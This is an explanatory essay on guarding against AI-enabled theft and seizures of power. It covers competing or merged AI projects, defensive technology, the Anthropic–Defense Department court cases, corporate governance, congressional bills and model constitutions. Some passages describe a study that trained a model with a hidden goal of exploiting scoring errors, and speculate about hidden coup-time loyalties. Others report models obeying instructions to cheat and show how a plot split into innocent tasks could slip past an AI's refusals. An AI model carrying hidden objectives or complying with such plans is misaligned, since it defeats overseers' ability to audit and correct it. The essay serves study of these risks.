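| Arrangement | Effect on theft and misuse by small groups | Effect on seizures of power |
|---|---|---|
| Several competing companies | More places to steal from, and pressure to release models early | Rivals can expose and resist a company that tries to take power |
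| One national project | One place to protect, with no domestic race | Whoever controls the project faces no equal inside the country |
| One international project | One set of rules, but staff from rival countries | Governments can check one another, but capturing the project could affect the whole world |

Suppose each project has an independent 10 percent chance of having its model stolen in a given year. With four projects, the chance of at least one theft is 34 percent (1 − 0.9^4). Merging them into one would reduce that to 10 percent, provided the merged project was no more attractive to thieves than each of the original four.

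Now suppose instead that each project has a 10 percent chance of being captured by someone who wants to seize power. With four projects, the chance that all of them are captured is only 0.01 percent, but the chance that at least one is captured is again 34 percent. Four projects are much safer than one if the other three can stop a captured project, but more dangerous if the captured project is so far ahead that the others cannot resist it.

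The chances are also unlikely to be independent. If the White House decides who may use Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, a president who wanted to abuse that power would not have to corrupt each company separately. Several companies protect a country best when they are about equally capable and no single official can command them all.

A national project would not stop other countries from racing, and might alarm them more than private companies do. An international project could reduce that fear, but its members would have to agree on what it may build and who may use it. The members could spread its data centres among themselves, as Oppenheimer's group proposed for nuclear plants. However, a government that seized a data centre could also copy any model inside it.

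### Building defences first

Restricting access would matter less if there were good defences against new weapons. In 2002, Bostrom proposed slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, a principle he calls differential technological development. Even if people eventually invent everything they can, the order matters. A vaccine that arrives before an engineered virus could save millions of people who would die if the vaccine came a year later.

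Nielsen sees considerable overlap with defensive acceleration, or d/acc, which Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, proposed in 2023. Buterin particularly favours defences that do not depend on a central authority. Nielsen objects that neither Buterin nor Bostrom explains how to make such work profitable. A company that makes the internet safer protects many people who never pay it, so companies do too little of this work. Nielsen suggests taxing AI companies for the harm their products cause, though setting a tax for harm that has not happened yet would be difficult.

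Software security offers examples of putting defence first. Anthropic's partners use Mythos Preview to check new code before releasing it, so they can fix the flaws it finds before attackers can exploit them. AI can also help rewrite old programs in languages that prevent common memory errors. These measures protect people without monitoring them.

Some pandemic defences have the same advantage. Better ventilation, stockpiles of good masks and testing sewage for new viruses would help against any outbreak, natural or deliberate, without anyone having to identify the attacker first. Bostrom also suggests that a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order instead of selling machines that make it. That would restrain terrorists more directly, but it would let those companies, and governments that could demand their records, see much of what biologists were working on.

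Defence may remain harder than attack in some fields. Amodei thinks this may make severe biological threats much harder to manage than cyberattacks. Bostrom accepts that differential development cannot solve a problem if destruction is easier than protection even with the best possible technology.

Defensive tools can also help attackers. According to Anthropic, the government was worried that people could get around Fable 5's safeguards by asking the model to read a program's code and fix any flaws. A programmer protecting a hospital would make the same request. Publishing a fix can also reveal the flaw to attackers, who can then exploit it against anyone who has not yet installed the update. Outside software, a country with a missile shield might be more willing to attack because it would have less to fear from retaliation.

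However, some defences are much safer than others. A missile shield gives its owner power over others only while they lack one, but a mask protects its wearer just as well when everyone else has one. Secure software is like a mask in this respect, though it would also keep some governments out of their own citizens' phones.

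## Limits on governments, companies and AI models

A president, a general or the head of an AI company would probably pass any vetting, so countries also need rules about what people with access may do. But anyone planning to seize power already expects to break the law, so a rule is most useful if it makes preparations hard to hide, or if other people can enforce it before the plotters are too strong to stop.

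### Limits on governments

In June 2026, Amodei proposed four limits on how democracies use AI against their own citizens. He wrote mainly about the United States, where he thinks existing protections are not fully equipped for AI. Those protections include the Fourth Amendment, which limits searches, and the Posse Comitatus Act of 1878, which makes it a crime to use the army to enforce civilian law unless the Constitution or Congress allows it.

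Amodei wants fully autonomous weapons to answer to courts, legislatures and senior officers instead of blindly following orders. A court or a panel of lawyers might hold an off switch, or developers might train the weapons to check for lawful authority themselves. An off switch would stop a determined president only if the president's staff could not disconnect it and the people holding it acted fast. Yoon's martial law in South Korea lasted about six hours, and few courts rule that quickly.

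He would also ban the use of fully autonomous weapons against Americans, including by the police. The Insurrection Act already lets a president send troops to put down a rebellion, and the president largely decides when there is one. The police would find a ban harder to evade than the army would, because police forces without such weapons would have to buy them and learn to use them before a coup. The army would still have the drones it bought for foreign wars, and a president willing to break the law could use those against Americans.

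Another gap concerns personal data that the government can buy. In 2018, the Supreme Court ruled that the government generally needs a warrant to get a long record of someone's phone locations from a phone company, but agencies have bought similar records from data brokers without one. AI makes these purchases far more revealing because it can analyse records that no agency has the staff to read. Closing the gap, as Amodei proposes, would stop agencies that obey the law from buying the records this way. It would also hamper agencies that don't, since companies could refuse to hand over records and tell the public why. But the records would still exist, and a government that ignored the courts could seize them.

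Amodei's remaining proposal is that people facing government action should have AI as capable as the government's. This could become part of the right to a lawyer or to due process. It depends heavily on working courts, since legal advice is little help to someone soldiers detain without a hearing. It could help more at an earlier stage, when a leader is still using prosecutions and legal loopholes to weaken opponents.

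International law adds few limits so far. Government experts have discussed autonomous weapons since 2017 under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, but they decide by consensus, so a single military power can block a treaty. In December 2024, the UN General Assembly voted 166 to 3 for a resolution calling for more talks. Russia voted against it. The convention also applies only to armed conflict and excludes riots and similar disturbances, so even a strict treaty under it might leave a government free to use armed drones against protesters.

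### Anthropic and the Defense Department

In 2026, Anthropic tried to limit what the US Defense Department could do with its AI, and the two ended up in court. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) sets out the facts, most of them undisputed. Intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic allowed them some uses that it forbade ordinary customers, including offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These prohibitions were only contract terms. Anthropic could not see how the department used the model and had no technical means of enforcing the terms.

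In autumn 2025, the department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, demanded permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that existing laws were not written for the surveillance that AI makes possible.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called these concerns understandable, but said the department had other suppliers who would never hold a veto over it. On February 24, 2026, he gave Anthropic three days to agree. Otherwise he would designate it a "supply chain risk", a label Congress created to keep saboteurs out of government systems, or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. The court pointed out that the second threat implied the company was essential to national security, which is hard to reconcile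 with calling it a danger.

Anthropic refused. On February 27, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company and accused it of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military".

The department also feared that Anthropic would interfere during a war. Under Secretary Emil Michael said the company's leaders had told him in December that the department would have to call them in real time to get an exception to the restrictions. He also said an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. The court saw no sign that Anthropic had tried to stop that use, and Amodei had told the department that the company did not object to it. But Michael's worry about the calls is reasonable, because a commander under attack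 can't wait for a company to approve an exception.

Two courts reached opposite conclusions. On August 27, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for its public criticism. She found that the company could not alter or shut down a model once the department had it. She also noted that Michael had emailed Amodei on March 4, the day after Hegseth formally designated the company a threat, to say they were "very close" to a deal.

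In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), decided on September 25, a D.C. Circuit appeals panel voted 2–1 to uphold a parallel designation under a different law. This law covers "any person" who manipulates a product, whereas the one in Lin's case concerns sabotage by an "adversary". According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the majority counted training Claude to refuse certain tasks as manipulation, whatever the company's motive. The majority also rejected the claim of retaliation, in a passage that Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree to* (2026) reproduces. The judges relied mainly on timing, because the department kept negotiating after Amodei publicly called for limits on AI weapons in January and acted only when the talks failed.

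Judge Karen Henderson dissented. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes her warning that contractors must now agree to the secretary's demands or risk being called a national security threat. She thought Congress meant the law for dangers such as foreign sabotage, not for an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its product.

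Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). It argued that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, 2026). On November 18, the government opposed the request (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Two days later, Morse predicted that the court would probably agree to a rehearing, because it has reversed three major pro-executive rulings since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

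For now, the department can keep Claude out of its systems and the work contractors do for it, but ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) notes that the September ruling does not bar Claude from the rest of the government. MeriTalk reported that the department had already completed about two-thirds of its move away from Anthropic by June.

So Anthropic's terms would not have restrained a determined government for long. One supplier's refusal can cause a delay and attract public attention, but the government can then buy from a company with looser terms. Stopping it would take a law or a refusal by every capable supplier. The appeals ruling makes such a collective refusal less likely, because it lets the department exclude suppliers who train their models to refuse work the department considers necessary.

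### Limits on companies

Companies need internal limits too. A developer could record every request to its most capable models, including requests from executives, and require several people to approve unusual ones, such as a large project on hacking or military planning. The people checking the records should not depend on the chief executive for their jobs. An executive might still run an unrecorded copy, but running millions of copies would take a very large number of chips. Auditors could compare the computing power in use with the recorded work and ask about any difference.

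Audits could also look for hidden loyalties. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to have the secret goal of exploiting errors in how developers score models' answers. They then challenged four teams to find the goal. The three teams with access to the model's training data and internal workings succeeded, while the fourth, which could only talk with the model, failed. Outside auditors would therefore need much more access than customers get. A loyalty that affected a model's behaviour only during a coup could be harder to find than the goal in this study, because it might leave no trace in ordinary conversations.

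Employees may notice misconduct that auditors miss. California's SB 53 protects some AI company employees who report catastrophic risks, but it defines these as risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. A secret plan to give one executive control of a military model might not meet that definition, although more general laws protect people who report crimes. Whistleblower protection will also matter less as AI replaces the employees who could report misconduct.

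A company can also give some power to people who do not profit from its decisions. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes a trust that is meant to have five trustees with no financial interest in the company. The trust holds special shares that let it elect directors. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) described a plan for it to choose one of five directors at first and eventually three. According to Ewan Kingston, a business ethics professor, its appointees became a majority of the board in April 2026.

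Critics doubt that the trust could defy the company's owners. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that stockholders could apparently overrule or abolish it under terms Anthropic had not published. Fortune (2026) reported in June that a supermajority of investors could still terminate it.

Anthropic's plan to go public would also give its founders more formal control. One special share will carry 50.1 percent of the votes on general shareholder matters, and the seven founders will decide together how to use it, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. The trust will still elect most of the board. But thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them, and that the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety.

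The trust therefore seems to protect fairly well against a chief executive acting alone, because the directors it appoints could dismiss that person. It would protect poorly against founders and employees acting together. The trustees also don't run the company from day to day, so they might learn of a plot too late. Amodei cites the trust as one way to separate power inside an AI company, and says the industry should explore stronger ones.

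### Three bills in Congress

By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals to regulate frontier AI. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up model evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. The measures it describes are mostly about general safety, so the effects on power concentration in the last column below are inferences.

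| Proposal | Distinctive features | Likely effect on misuse by a company's leaders |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | No binding federal safety standards | Small, unless evaluators look for hidden loyalties |
| MONITOR Act | Government approval before a company releases an advanced model | Small if the leaders use a model privately without releasing it |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside companies, liability for models' unintended actions against third parties, and possible limits on how fast capabilities grow | Larger, because evaluators might notice suspicious internal use, but the liability would not cover deliberate misuse |

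The SAFE AI Act would do the most to address secret misuse, but most of its measures would take 18 months to take effect. In that time, the length of tasks AI can complete would grow about 32-fold at the rate METR measured.

All three proposals would also give the executive branch more power. The Commerce Department answers to the president, who might want it to block a critic's model or approve an ally's. Evaluators inside the companies could tell the president about new capabilities before Congress or the courts knew of them. Amodei's own plan for government testing partly addresses this by letting the government block models only because of four risks (cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that worsens the others) and by including protections against political favouritism. Congress could go further by making the regulator independent of the president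 and requiring it to share its findings with both parties.

None of the three is law, and unfinished bills lapse when the new Congress begins in January 2027.

### Limits on AI models

If AI replaces soldiers and officials, it could also take over their role of refusing illegitimate orders. Anthropic gives this as a reason for limiting what Claude may do in the constitution it published for the model in January 2026. The company absolutely forbids Claude to help anyone, including Anthropic, seize extreme and illegitimate military, economic or social control. In less extreme cases, Claude is supposed to consider whether people are gaining power through a fair process, whether courts, elections or the press can still hold them to account, and whether they are acting openly. Anthropic wrote the constitution for its general-access models and acknowledges that some specialised models do not fully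 fit it.

OpenAI reorganised its equivalent document, the Model Spec, in October 2026. According to *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the foundation is now faithfulness to human intent, within firm boundaries that OpenAI sets. The other main values are human agency, harm minimisation, honesty and care. Faithfulness alone would not stop an aspiring dictator, whose intentions are also human, so the boundaries and other values would have to. In the 2025 version, OpenAI said it would not allow people to use its models for mass surveillance or to erode participation in civic life.

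Written rules are weak evidence of how a model will behave. Researchers have tests such as *PowerBench*, but nobody can test a model in a real coup. Comparing models with the people they might replace would be useful. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025), Nils Köbis and colleagues asked people and language models to carry out tasks for someone else, sometimes with instructions to cheat for money. The models obeyed instructions to cheat outright more often than the people did. Those models are now old, and cheating for small sums is very different from helping a coup, but the result gives reason not to assume that an AI official would refuse as often as a human one.

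Training a model to refuse restrains its customers much more than its developer. The company's leaders could retrain the model to obey them, and so could anyone who stole its weights.

### An order that may be unconstitutional

Suppose a president, citing a bomb threat, orders the AI system that runs the army's security robots to seal off the legislature. The president is the lawful commander, and the threat may be real. But the legislators plan to vote in two hours on ending a state of emergency the president declared that morning, and no court has ruled on the order.

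An AI that obeyed every order from a lawful superior would seal the building, while one that obeyed only constitutional orders would have to guess what a court would decide. American soldiers may generally presume that an order is lawful unless it is patently illegal, and an order to seal a building after a bomb threat does not look illegal. This presumption is less dangerous with human soldiers than with AI because each soldier judges separately and some will hesitate, as they did in South Korea.

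The questions in Anthropic's constitution are more helpful here. The president may well have followed a proper process, but the order would keep the legislature from meeting, and only the legislature could end the emergency that day. The AI could therefore do what protects people from a bomb and refuse what would only help a coup. It could evacuate and search the building, and escort the legislators to another hall to vote. It should refuse to stop them from meeting, which would be a very small loss to a president worried only about a bomb. It should refuse openly, so that the president can go to court or find human soldiers willing to carry out the order.

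A clever plotter could make a plan much harder for an AI to recognize, for example by dividing it into tasks that each look innocent. One copy of the AI might close roads for repairs while another shut down a phone network and a third changed the legislators' travel arrangements, and none of them would know enough to object. A judge on duty who could see all the robots' orders might notice the plot, and would need the power to make the robots stand down.

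### Who decides what a model refuses?

A model that can refuse a president's orders gives some power to the company that trained it. This was Hegseth's main complaint, and it is serious even if his response was illegal. Voters can remove a president but not the head of an AI company. A company could also give a million robots the same values, so one mistake or hidden motive would affect them all. The appeals judges who ruled against Anthropic thought the department could reasonably fear that a defence system using Claude might "fail to engage".

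The power to refuse orders is still much smaller than the power to give them. A company cannot start a war or arrest anyone by having its model refuse certain orders, and a government with several suppliers can replace that company. But an army that depended on one model could not replace it in the middle of a battle, so a refusal might decide who won.

It would probably be better if neither the company nor the president chose the rules alone. A legislature could list orders that no military AI may carry out, such as arresting legislators to prevent a vote or stopping an election, and courts could interpret the list. Every supplier would train its models to follow the list, and the army would test them before use. Commanders would know in advance what the AI would refuse, and would never have to ask the company for permission. A president with a loyal legislature could change the list, but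 the change would be public, and everyone else might see it as a warning.

### International agreements

Such laws would not restrain other countries. Members of Amodei's proposed coalition of democracies would have to adopt safeguards like the ones he wants for the United States. In return, they would share chips, a common defence against hostile AI, and the economic benefits of AI. He hopes these rewards will gradually attract less democratic countries.

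Each member would keep full authority over its own affairs, so the coalition's main punishment for breaking the rules would be expulsion. That might deter a small country that needed the other members' chips, but it would be much less of a threat to the United States, because the other members would depend on American chips and models.

Britain is seeking an agreement among a wider group of countries. On November 30, 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, according to the Prime Minister's Office in *We need to draw a line in the sand*. Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

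The G20 includes China and Russia, so the compact could reach governments that Amodei's coalition would at first leave out. But those governments are unlikely to sign anything that limits how they treat their own citizens. A promise of human control might reduce the risk that AI takes power for itself, but a dictator could keep that promise while ruling through obedient AI. The independent checks could do more to prevent such a dictatorship if they covered how governments use AI as well as how companies build it.
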